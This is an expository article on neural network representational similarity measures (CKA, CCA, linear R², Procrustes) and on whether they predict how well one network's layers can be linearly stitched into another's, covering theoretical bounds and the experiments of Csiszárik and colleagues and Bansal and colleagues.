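# Does similarity between neural networks' representations predict how well one can be linearly mapped or stitched into the other?

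## Similarity measures, linear maps and stitched networks

An artificial neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, or neurons. A layer with 512 neurons therefore turns each input, such as a photograph, into 512 numbers. The activations for n inputs form a table with n rows, one per input, and one column per neuron. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as this table.

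Two networks with the same design and the same training data still end up with different tables, because training starts from random weights. Part of the difference is trivial, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that lead out of them, exchanges two columns of the table without changing the function the network computes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested how much of the difference such reordering explains. They trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Then they looked in one network for a counterpart to each neuron of another. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fourth layer 92% had none. Some features existed in only one network. In other cases, small groups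 of neurons in both networks covered the same space of patterns along different axes, so one neuron in the first network corresponded to a weighted mixture of several in the second.

A weighted mixture is a linear map, which takes little computation to fit, so one can ask whether a network could work from another's activations after a linear translation. Engineers already do something similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large networks are converging on a common representation. Their evidence includes a vision model joined to a language model by a single linear projection, which worked well enough to caption images. Testing every pair of layers is slow, because two networks of fifty layers each have 2,500 pairs, and each pair needs its own training run. Computing a similarity score requires only the two tables of activations and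 some matrix arithmetic. If the score predicted the results of the training runs, researchers could skip most of them.

### Stitched networks

The stitching test goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet with those of another network. When they joined the two parts directly, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of ImageNet images. They then trained a linear "stitching layer" at the joint. With early layers from another ImageNet network, the error fell to 43%, the same as for the uncut AlexNet, when the joint came after the first convolutional layer, and to 50% when it came after the fifth. With early layers from a network trained to recognise places, the error at the fifth layer was 65%.

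The network that supplies the early layers is the source, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. With T for the stitching layer, the stitched network is

receiver-top ∘ T ∘ source-bottom

which reads from right to left: run the input through the source's early layers, apply T, and run the result through the receiver's remaining layers. Both halves stay frozen. T is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a matrix M and adds a constant vector. In convolutional image networks, whose activations form a grid of positions, T is a 1×1 convolution, which applies one and the same affine map at every position. In transformers it applies one map at every token; Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, placed a linear layer of this sort between the residual streams (the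 running sums that carry information from layer to layer) of small language models.

T has to be simple because a powerful T could learn the task by itself, and its success would reveal little about the source. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained network with random weights as the source. The stitched network performed poorly, especially when the stitch was at a late layer. Fully retraining the receiver's later layers instead might not distinguish a trained source from a random one.

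There are two common ways to find T. Task-loss matching trains it on the job: it looks for the T that minimises the average of

loss( receiver-top(T(source-bottom(x))), y )

over inputs x with labels y, adjusting only the weights of T. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, let the receiver's own outputs stand in for the labels, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver. They also tried the true labels and found the two sets of results very highly correlated.

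Direct matching needs no labels and never runs the receiver's later layers. It asks only that T's output lie close to the activations which the receiver's own early layers produce for the same input. Let A be the source's table of activations and B the receiver's, for the same n inputs in the same order, with the mean subtracted from every column. Write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Direct matching minimises ‖AM − B‖, and the solution is

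M = A⁺B

where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A. When no column of A is a combination of the others, A⁺ is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ and this is ordinary least squares. In an image network every grid position of every image contributes a row, so a few images go a long way: Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, fitted the map from 100.

Li and colleagues had already fitted direct maps between networks, which they called mapping layers. They added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and in the first layer about five source neurons were enough to predict each target neuron. From the third layer on, their fits were poor for reasons they did not understand. Csiszárik and colleagues point to the training procedure, which can get stuck in a bad solution. To avoid this, they start task-loss matching from A⁺B. The two methods can still produce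 very different results. In a related experiment with flipped images, Lenc and Vedaldi noticed that the map with the smaller reconstruction error did not always give better classification.

The usual score for a stitched network is relative accuracy, its accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver gets 90% right and the stitched network gets 81% right, the relative accuracy is 0.9. Bansal and colleagues instead use the stitching penalty, the stitched network's loss minus the receiver's. The penalty can be negative, because a better source's early layers sometimes improve on the ones they replace.

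Stitching can also work better in one direction than the other. Brown and colleagues compared language models that differed in their nonlinear function, some using GeLU and others SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model hurt performance less than the reverse. Most similarity measures give the same score in both directions, so they cannot predict this difference.

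### The measures

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) distinguishes functional similarity (whether two representations support the same behaviour on a task) from representational similarity (whether they encode the inputs in the same way). Relative accuracy is a measure of functional similarity, while everything below concerns representational similarity. A and B are still the centred tables of source and receiver.

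**Linear R²** is the error of direct matching turned into a score:

R² = 1 − ‖AM − B‖² / ‖B‖², with M = A⁺B

Linear regression R² is the share of the variance in the receiver's activations that the best linear map from the source explains. A value of 1 means that the map reproduces the receiver's activations exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting their average for every input. Swapping the source and receiver usually changes the value.

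**Procrustes distance** allows only an orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation or reflection:

d(A, B) = min ‖AQ − B‖ = (‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖∗)^½

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the best Q is UVᵀ. Balogh and Jelasity, among others, report the square of this distance.

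**Linear CKA**, or centered kernel alignment, compares inputs with inputs and so needs no matching of neurons at all. The matrix AAᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the source, and BBᵀ does the same for the receiver. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when one treats each as a single long vector, and it simplifies to

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

Statisticians have known the formula for linear CKA as the RV coefficient since 1976. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made it the field's standard tool with a test in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts, then used each measure to find, for each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA gave the correct match 99.3% of the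 time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the canonical-correlation measures.

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA), the older approach, looks for a weighted sum of source neurons and a weighted sum of receiver neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Aw, Bv) over all weight vectors w and v

It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, up to p pairs, where p is the width of the narrower layer. The score is the mean of the correlations, (1/p) Σρᵢ, or the mean of their squares. The trouble is that a faint, noisy direction counts as much as a dominant one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore discards the weakest principal components of each table first, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps everything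 and takes a weighted average:

PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of source neurons and aⱼ contains the activations of the j-th source neuron, so directions that account for more of the original activations get more weight. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA also amounts to a weighted CCA, in which each pair of directions counts in proportion to the variance it carries in both representations.

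**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance between each pair of inputs in each representation, then checks whether ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order in both.

**Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment** measures how many close neighbours two representations share. For each input, one finds the k most similar other inputs in each representation and calculates the fraction that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives this score and linear CKA from the same tables of dot products, but the neighbour score uses far less of the information in them. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, it depends on which inputs are neighbours and not on how near they are. The number of inputs also matters. Huh and colleagues used k =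 10 and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, for which chance would give a score of about 0.01. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections, the trend for better language models to align more closely with vision models weakened.

### Which changes each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a change if applying the change to a representation doesn't alter the score. Three kinds of change matter here. Rotations and reflections, which include any reordering of the neurons, preserve all distances and angles between the inputs' representations. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also shear the representation and stretch or shrink it by different amounts in different directions, as long as it maps no direction to zero. The table draws on Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues.

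| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear R² | no change | no change | no change if applied to the source; changes if applied to the receiver |
| Procrustes distance | no change | changes, unless both tables first get unit norm | changes |
| Linear CKA | no change | no change | changes |
| CCA | no change | no change | no change |
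| SVCCA | no change | no change | no change only if the same components survive the cut |
| PWCCA | changes | no change | changes |
| RSA | depends on how one measures the distance between inputs | no change | changes |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment | no change | no change | changes |

The last column matters most because an affine stitching layer can apply any invertible linear map. For example, a source layer might have 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and the receiver layer might have the same activations except that those of 99 neurons are ten times smaller. The stitching layer only has to divide those 99 neurons' activations by ten. Linear R² and CCA are both 1, and the stitched network works exactly as well as the receiver, but linear CKA is about 0.20. A low CKA can therefore reflect a difference that the stitching layer would remove.

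Almudévar and Ortega treat each similarity measure as implicitly permitting a certain set of maps, where a larger set can raise the best achievable fit but never lower it. In fully connected networks, they compared CKA with the R² of a map that could only rotate and rescale. Across many pairs of layers, CKA shared 94% of its variance with that R², compared with 91% for RSA and 65% for SVCCA. CKA therefore comes close to measuring how well a rotation and a change of scale would map the source's activations onto the receiver's, which is a stricter requirement than affine stitching imposes.

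In image networks, two representations can also have high CKA and still stitch poorly. Shuffling the grid positions of a layer's activations in the same way for every image is a rotation of the full activation vector, so it leaves CKA unchanged. A 1×1 convolution treats each position separately and cannot undo the shuffle, so the receiving network gets spatially scrambled input. Bansal and colleagues use this case to argue that rotation may be the wrong invariance for a similarity measure. They also consider adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. This lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can give the noise columns zero weight.

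Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against using CCA, although it has the same invariance as the affine stitching layer. First, a theorem shows that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, with activations of full rank, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the layer has learned. (With that many source neurons, linear regression also fits perfectly on those inputs, so R² is informative only on fresh ones.) Second, the amount of variance along a direction is informative. Networks from different random starts tend to agree on their high-variance directions, and CCA discards that agreement. CCA also can't help choose between stitching layers because, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out, a linear stitching layer doesn't affect its score, even if training improves the layer. CKA has a milder form of this problem. Rotating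 T's output doesn't change the score, but most rotations would ruin the receiver's performance because its later layers depend on particular axes.

### Three outcomes to predict

Whether similarity predicts a successful transfer depends on what counts as success, and the literature uses at least three standards.

The narrowest test of how well one network maps into another is regression error at the layer where they are joined, which measures how closely a linear map can bring the source's activations to the receiver's. Linear R² gives this error by definition on the inputs used to fit the map, so the open question is whether other similarity measures predict it, and how well any measure predicts the error on new inputs. Regression error weights each direction in the receiver's activations by its variance, regardless of how the later layers use that direction.

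Stitched accuracy also depends on the receiver's later layers. These may amplify a small error in one direction and be unaffected by a large error in another, so linear maps with the same R² can give very different accuracies. Under task-loss matching, the stitching layer need not reproduce the receiver's activations, and Balogh and Jelasity argue that high accuracy is then poor evidence that the representations are similar.

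The most demanding standard is that altering the source's activations has the same effect on the receiver's output as if the receiver's own early layers had produced the alteration. For example, someone might alter the source's activations to represent a larger animal in the picture, then pass them to the receiver. High accuracy doesn't show that a network meets this standard, because a classifier with ten categories needs only enough information to choose among ten labels. It can reach a relative accuracy of 1 even if most of what the source encoded has no influence on the result.

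## What the mathematics guarantees

If a linear map turns the source's activations into exactly the receiver's, the stitched network produces the same output as the receiver for every input, because the receiver's later layers get the same activations as usual. Two separately trained networks never match exactly, though, and most of the theory is about what can still be guaranteed when the mismatch is small. Very little can be guaranteed without knowing something about the receiver's later layers.

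### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega treat stitching and similarity as two uses of one quantity, usable information. The idea comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message carries a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover them. To anyone else it is noise. Usable information counts only what a chosen set of predictors can extract. This set is the predictive family, V, and it might contain, for example, all linear classifiers. For a representation Z and a label Y,

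I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that a predictor in V can reach when given Z. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the right answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average cross-entropy when the predictor is given no input. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is the ordinary mutual information between Y and Z.

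Usable information about the label can grow as a signal passes through a network, even though ordinary information can only shrink. Processing creates no new information, but it can make existing information easier to use (*Data Checklist*, 2024).

To bring in stitching, Almudévar and Ortega choose a special family. Let h be the receiver's later layers. The family contains h, which reads the receiver's representation B, and every combination of h with an allowed stitching layer, which reads the source's representation A. Their Proposition 4.2 gives the usable information about the label that B adds to A:

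I_V(B → Y | A) = max(0, L_stitch − L_receiver)

L_stitch is the loss of the best stitched network, and L_receiver is the loss of the intact receiver. The formula follows because the information that B adds is the best loss with A alone minus the best loss with both A and B. With A alone, only the stitched networks are available, so the best loss is L_stitch. With both, every predictor in the family still reads only one of the two, so the best loss is the smaller of L_stitch and L_receiver.

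This is the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues with negative values set to zero. The result is close to a definition, because it follows mostly from the choice of family, and it doesn't help predict when the penalty will be small. It also refers to the best possible stitching layer, so if training doesn't find it, the measured loss overstates the missing information.

### Why direction matters

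A stitching layer cannot add information about the input, so it cannot restore something the receiver's later layers need if the source has discarded it. A stitch in the opposite direction may still work perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega illustrate this with the input and output of a single layer. A stitching layer of unlimited complexity can always map the input to the output, since it can copy the layer, but it can't map the output back to the input if the layer has lost information.

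With an affine stitching layer, the forward direction can fail too. Most layers contain a nonlinear function, which an affine map cannot reproduce, and a linear map may be able to recover the label from a later representation but not from an earlier one. So one can't tell from depth alone which direction will work better.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in both directions. They state that, with unlimited stitching layers and optimal later layers, both stitches are perfect exactly when the two representations hold identical information about the label. Identical information does guarantee that both stitches succeed, but two perfect stitches show only that the representations are equally informative, which is a weaker condition. For example, suppose that two representations each encode a yes-or-no label with a 10% error rate, and that their errors are independent. Either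 can replace the other without losing accuracy, because their error rates are the same. But their information is not identical, since seeing both tells you more than seeing one. When they agree, the answer is more certain.

### R² and the choice of allowed maps

To get a measure of representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega replace the label with the receiver's activations. They assume that each representation is a deterministic function of the input, and that prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same fixed variance in every direction. Under that assumption, minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising squared error. Dividing by the variance of B gives a score:

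S_V(A → B) = 1 − min ‖ψ(A) − B‖² / ‖B‖²

where the minimum is over all maps ψ in V. If V contains the affine maps, this is linear R². If it contains only rotations and reflections, it is the Procrustes distance converted to a score. A symmetric version takes the lower of the two directions.

Because of the equal-variance assumption, the score takes no account of which directions the receiver's later layers use.

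By Proposition 4.5, a larger family of maps never gives a lower score, because the minimum error over more maps cannot be higher. The scores for different families can differ widely, as in a version of the earlier example with 100 neurons. Let A have 100 uncorrelated columns, each with variance 1, and let B be the same except that one column is ten times larger. As before, R² is 1. The best rotation is the identity, which leaves a squared error of 9² = 81, compared with a total variance of 199 in B and 100 in A. The scores are 0.59 from A to B and 0.19 from B to A, so the symmetric score is 0.19. Also allowing one overall change of scale raises the symmetric score to 0.60.

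Linear CKA is about 0.20, also as before. Dividing out the number of inputs,

‖AᵀB‖² = 10² + 99 = 199

‖AᵀA‖ = √100 = 10 and ‖BᵀB‖ = √(100² + 99) ≈ 100.5

CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.20

### What perfect similarity guarantees

Corollary 4.8 is the main link between the two kinds of similarity. It states that representations that are similar under V are also functionally similar under V, for every task whose label is a deterministic function of the input. The proof uses ψ, a map in V that takes A exactly to B, as the stitching layer. Then h(ψ(a)) = h(b) for every input, so the two losses are equal and B adds no usable information. The inverse of ψ gives the same result in the other direction.

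The corollary requires a lossless map, meaning one that reproduces the receiver's activations exactly and has an inverse in the same family. The family must also be closed under composition, as affine maps are, so that applying two allowed maps in succession gives another allowed map. Finally, the stitching layer must be able to carry out the map. A 1×1 convolution can't rearrange grid positions, so the corollary doesn't cover 1×1 convolutions when those positions are shuffled.

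Almudévar and Ortega also argue, in Proposition 4.7, that functional similarity on a detailed task implies functional similarity on any coarser one. If two representations are interchangeable for telling apart 100 kinds of object, they should also be interchangeable for sorting those objects into 20 broader groups, because we can keep the same stitching layer and merge the outputs within each group. On this view, representational similarity is the limiting case of functional similarity, where the task is to reconstruct the whole input.

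The proof assumes that two networks with the same average loss on the detailed task also have the same average loss on the coarser one, which is not true in general. A network that confuses cats with dogs can have the same loss on the detailed task as one that confuses cats with trucks, but only the second makes mistakes when the task is to separate animals from vehicles. The assumption holds when the stitched network and the receiver make the same prediction on each input, which a lossless map ensures.

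The converse of Corollary 4.8 fails because a task may need only part of what a representation contains. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden representation can vary while a network with two linear layers still solves its task. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels them. In one demonstration, the hidden representations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

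An affine stitching layer can undo Q, but Q generally lowers CKA and RSA similarity scores. Irrelevant content in the receiver also lowers R², because the source may lack the information needed to predict it, but it doesn't affect the stitched output.

Some solutions leave the hidden representation much less free to vary. Braun and colleagues proved that when the total squared size of the weights is as small as possible, the representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, so two such networks trained on the same data have a CKA of 1. They also found that networks that tolerate random changes to their weights must use task-specific representations, while networks that tolerate noisy inputs need not. Their simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. These results suggest that CKA might be informative about trained networks, even though it ignores only rotation and rescaling,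 because training may favour solutions that differ in little else.

### Near-perfect similarity

Corollary 4.8 might seem to imply that nearly perfect similarity gives nearly perfect stitching. A small example shows that it does not. Let u and v be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let v be positive half the time. The receiver's layer has two neurons and the source's has one:

B = (10u, v) and A = 10u

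The label is the sign of v. The receiver can read v directly and is always right. The best linear map from the source reproduces the first neuron and predicts the average, 0, for the second. It misses a variance of 1 out of 101, so

R² = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

CKA = 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1)) ≈ 0.99995

The source's activations are independent of the label, so any network that reads them through any stitching layer, linear or not, is right half the time, which gives a relative accuracy of 0.5. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises R² to 0.999999 but leaves the stitched network at chance. No score below 1 is high enough to guarantee stitched accuracy on all tasks.

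Changing the source's neuron from 10u to v produces the opposite case. R² and CKA both fall to about 0.01, but the stitched network is always right, because the stitching layer sends v to (0, v) and the receiver uses the sign of v.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret CKA in a way that explains both results. They consider a decoder that estimates a target, one number per input, from a weighted sum of neurons, with a penalty on large weights. They fit one decoder to each representation for the same target and compare the outputs. Linear CKA is the average agreement between these outputs over random targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because of the penalty, the decoders rely mostly on high-variance directions. In the example, both decoders rely mainly on u for most targets, so their outputs agree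 almost completely. But when the target is v, the source's decoder recovers nothing.

If the penalty is on the size of the readout instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the mean squared correlation of CCA. So CKA and CCA average over the same tasks but differ in how hard they treat a low-variance signal as being to use. In a stitched network, that difficulty depends on the receiver's later layers, which training may have given large weights on a low-variance direction.

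Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement on the best and worst possible targets, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the two representations. The worst case is rarely informative, because when there are more inputs than neurons, a given decoder cannot detect some targets at all, and the smallest eigenvalue is at most zero. Learning more than the average agreement requires specifying the task.

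Procrustes distance is somewhat stricter. Harvey and colleagues proved that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance forces the average difference between the two readouts to be small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the representations lies in few directions, because many small discrepancies can add up to a large distance while barely affecting an average over tasks. Harvey and colleagues count the directions that matter using the participation ratio, which is at least 2 for this difference under the normalisation used here. If the average squared difference between readouts is 0.01, the Procrustes distance cannot exceed 0.38 when the ratio is 2, but it can reach 1, out of a maximum of 1.41, when the ratio is 100.

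### When the later layers change slowly

In the example with u and v, the residual was small relative to the total variance, but the receiver's output depended on it entirely. A guarantee for near-perfect similarity therefore needs a limit on how strongly the later layers respond to small changes. The usual one is a Lipschitz bound. The receiver's later layers g are κ-Lipschitz if

‖g(b) − g(b′)‖ ≤ κ‖b − b′‖

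for all activations b and b′. In other words, they never magnify a distance by more than a factor of κ.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, used this condition to bound the loss of a stitched network. Let E be the average squared error of the best linear map from source to receiver, so that E = (1 − R²) × the total variance of B. For squared loss, their Theorem 1 states

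L_stitch ≤ L_receiver + κ²E + 2κ√(E · L_receiver)

The right-hand side is a perfect square, so this is the same as

√L_stitch ≤ √L_receiver + κ√E

The proof uses the least-squares map as the stitching layer. On each input, the stitched output differs from the receiver's by at most κ times the error at the joint, so the mean squared difference is at most κ²E. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the cross term between this difference and the receiver's own errors. The best stitching layer under task-loss matching has a loss no higher than that of the least-squares map, so the bound holds for both ways of finding T.

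The bound contains κ√E rather than R² alone. Dividing the receiver's activations by ten divides E by a hundred and leaves R² unchanged. The later layers then need weights ten times larger to produce the same outputs, so κ increases tenfold and the bound does not change.

If v in the earlier example is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the receiver's task is to output v, then κ is 1, E is 1 and the receiver's loss is 0, so the bound on the stitched loss is 1. The best stitched network always outputs 0 and has a loss of exactly 1, which is no better than ignoring the input, even though R² is 0.99. If the task is to output u instead, the receiver's later layer divides the first neuron by ten, so κ is 0.1 and the bound falls to 0.01, while the true loss is 0. The bound is loose here because a single κ covers all directions, including the one the later layer doesn't use.

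Accuracy needs a further step, since a small change in output can still change which class comes first. Call the gap between the receiver's highest class score and its second highest the margin. If the error at the joint has length e, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·κe, so the predicted class stays the same whenever the margin is larger than that. It follows that, for any threshold m,

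share of changed predictions ≤ share of inputs with margin below m + 2κ²E/m²

A receiver with wide margins on most inputs therefore tolerates a larger residual than one whose margins are often narrow. None of the similarity measures includes the margin or κ.

κ can be very large for a deep network because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024. This is a worst case, and finding out how close errors come to it requires measurements on real networks.

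The theorem by Insulla and colleagues bounds stitching error using the regression residual, although they describe it as a bound by kernel alignment, the type of measure to which CKA belongs. CKA can be a poor guide to that residual. In the example with 100 neurons, CKA is only 0.20 although the residual is zero. In the example with u and v, CKA is 0.99995 although the residual is as large as the signal required for the task. The theorem therefore supports using the regression error together with κ, but gives no comparable support for using CKA.

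Two of their other results concern what stitching can reveal. The first applies when the later parts of both networks are linear, as when one stitches just before the final layer. The best stitched network then has the same loss as the best linear readout from the source, because a linear map followed by a linear readout is itself a linear readout. The receiver therefore contributes nothing, and the stitch is a linear probe of the source. The argument works only if the receiver's last layer can produce any combination of outputs, which requires at least as many neurons as outputs.

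The second result applies when the source's own later layers could, with other weights, compute anything that the stitching layer and the receiver's later layers compute together. This is plausible when the stitch skips forward, from a point far from the source's output to a point nearer the receiver's. The stitched network then cannot beat the best version of the source network. Combined with the bound above, this gives

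κ√E ≥ √L_source − √L_receiver

If the source has a loss of 0.04 and the receiver has a loss of 0.01, κ√E must be at least 0.1. So a large gap in loss rules out a close linear match, unless the receiver's later layers are very sensitive to changes in their input.

### From similar outputs to similar representations

Other theorems start instead from the networks' outputs and show when a linear map connects their representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), give every label y a vector g(y), and assign each label a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the next token as the label. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, an invertible linear map relates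 their final representations.

The proof starts from the difference in log-probability between a label y and a reference label y₀, which is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) and must be the same in both models. If L is a matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for as many labels as f(x) has dimensions, and L′ is the matrix for the same labels in the second model, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Inverting Lᵀ gives the linear map from f′(x) to f(x). This requires enough labels to make the columns of L linearly independent. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand dimensions.

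Real models never have identical outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They measured output similarity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They constructed two models that both represent inputs in clusters, one per label, but arrange the clusters in a different order. As they lengthened the label vectors, both models became more confident and the arrangement of the unlikely labels mattered less. The KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

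Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. A linear map of the plane can preserve or reverse the order of clusters around a circle, but can't otherwise change it. Two networks with nearly the same performance can therefore be hard to stitch even at the last layer. The linear-probe result of Insulla and colleagues doesn't apply here because there are more labels than dimensions.

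A stricter measure of output similarity restores the link. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before their conversion to probabilities. With d² for the average squared distance between the two models' centred logits and m for the number of dimensions, they proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

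where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. Here too the guarantee is only as good as the weakest direction. If part of the representation barely affects the logits, μ is tiny and the bound is empty.

A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if neither model gives any label a probability below some minimum, but the limit is too loose to be of much use. With a minimum of 0.001, the squared logit distance can be about 190,000 times the divergence, so even a divergence of 0.0001 allows a squared distance of 19.

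Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, students that minimised KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.52. Students that minimised the squared distance between their logits and the teacher's reached 49.3% and 0.76. On a dataset of synthetic bird images, they also tested whether a linear classifier could find attributes such as crest colour in the students' representations, as it could in the teacher's. The classifier did barely better than guessing among the 33 attributes with the KL students, even though those students predicted the bird's class well. It recovered much more of what the teacher encoded from the students that matched logits.

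These theorems cover only the final representation, and they require both models to have the same number of labels and dimensions. Extending them to earlier layers would require proving that a network's outputs determine its intermediate representations up to some simple map, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem. Braun and colleagues' results show that a linear network's outputs alone leave those representations largely undetermined.

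## Experiments that separate similarity from stitched accuracy

The example with u and v shows that similarity can fail to predict stitched accuracy in a network built for the purpose. In 2021, two groups independently compared the two measures in trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues tracked similarity scores while they trained a stitching layer. Bansal and colleagues compared CKA with stitching for networks that had learned from different data or by different methods. Both groups used image classifiers that are small by today's standards, so their exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. Their experimental designs matter more, because some of the results follow from the design alone.

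### One pair of networks, two stitching layers

Csiszárik and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture from different random initialisations, cut a pair at the same layer and joined them with a single 1×1 convolution. Tiny-10, the ten-layer network on which Kornblith and colleagues had tested CKA, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections, classified photographs from CIFAR-10. Inception V1, a larger network, recognised 40 attributes of faces in CelebA. At each layer, the group fitted T by direct matching and by task-loss matching, and averaged the results over ten runs.

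Without a stitching layer, the joined CIFAR-10 networks failed. The cross-entropy between the stitched network's outputs and the receiver's averaged 4.69 for ResNet-20 and 6.99 for Tiny-10, worse than the roughly 2.3 from giving all ten classes equal probability. Task-loss matching brought ResNet-20 close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and the group found no layer where it failed. In the worst case, after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, relative accuracy was 0.8. Direct matching did clearly worse. It worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers.

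Both stitching layers joined the same two networks, so every similarity score between source and receiver was the same for both. That means no such score can explain why one layer worked where the other failed. Anyone who claims that similarity predicts stitching therefore has to specify the method for finding T.

At later layers, a direct map restricted to rotations and reflections did as well as the unrestricted least-squares map, so shearing and stretching, which R² allows and CKA does not, did not help there. When ResNet-20s of one to four times the standard width were stitched using task-loss matching, relative accuracy rose with width and was roughly 0.975 or more at the six layers shown. Networks trained on different datasets, ImageNet and CelebA, also lost surprisingly little accuracy when stitched.

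These accuracies are lower bounds, because training may miss the best stitching layer. For one pair of networks, Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitching layers from random starts and 50 from the least-squares solution. Most reached similar accuracy, but training sometimes got stuck, and starting from the least-squares solution was more reliable. Successful stitching layers can also differ considerably. In most layers of Tiny-10, a weighted average of two successful stitching matrices worked about as well as either one, but this often failed in the first three layers.

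### Similarity scores during training

To see whether similarity follows performance, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched two Tiny-10 networks at the third layer. They initialized T with the least-squares solution and trained it on the task loss for 5,000 steps. During training, they computed CKA, R², CCA and SVCCA between T's output and the receiver's own activations.

Performance improved while similarity fell. Cross-entropy to the receiver's outputs dropped substantially, within a range of about 1.1 to 0.4. CKA varied between runs but declined on average, staying between about 0.87 and 0.94. R² fell by at most about 0.01 and stayed above 0.95.

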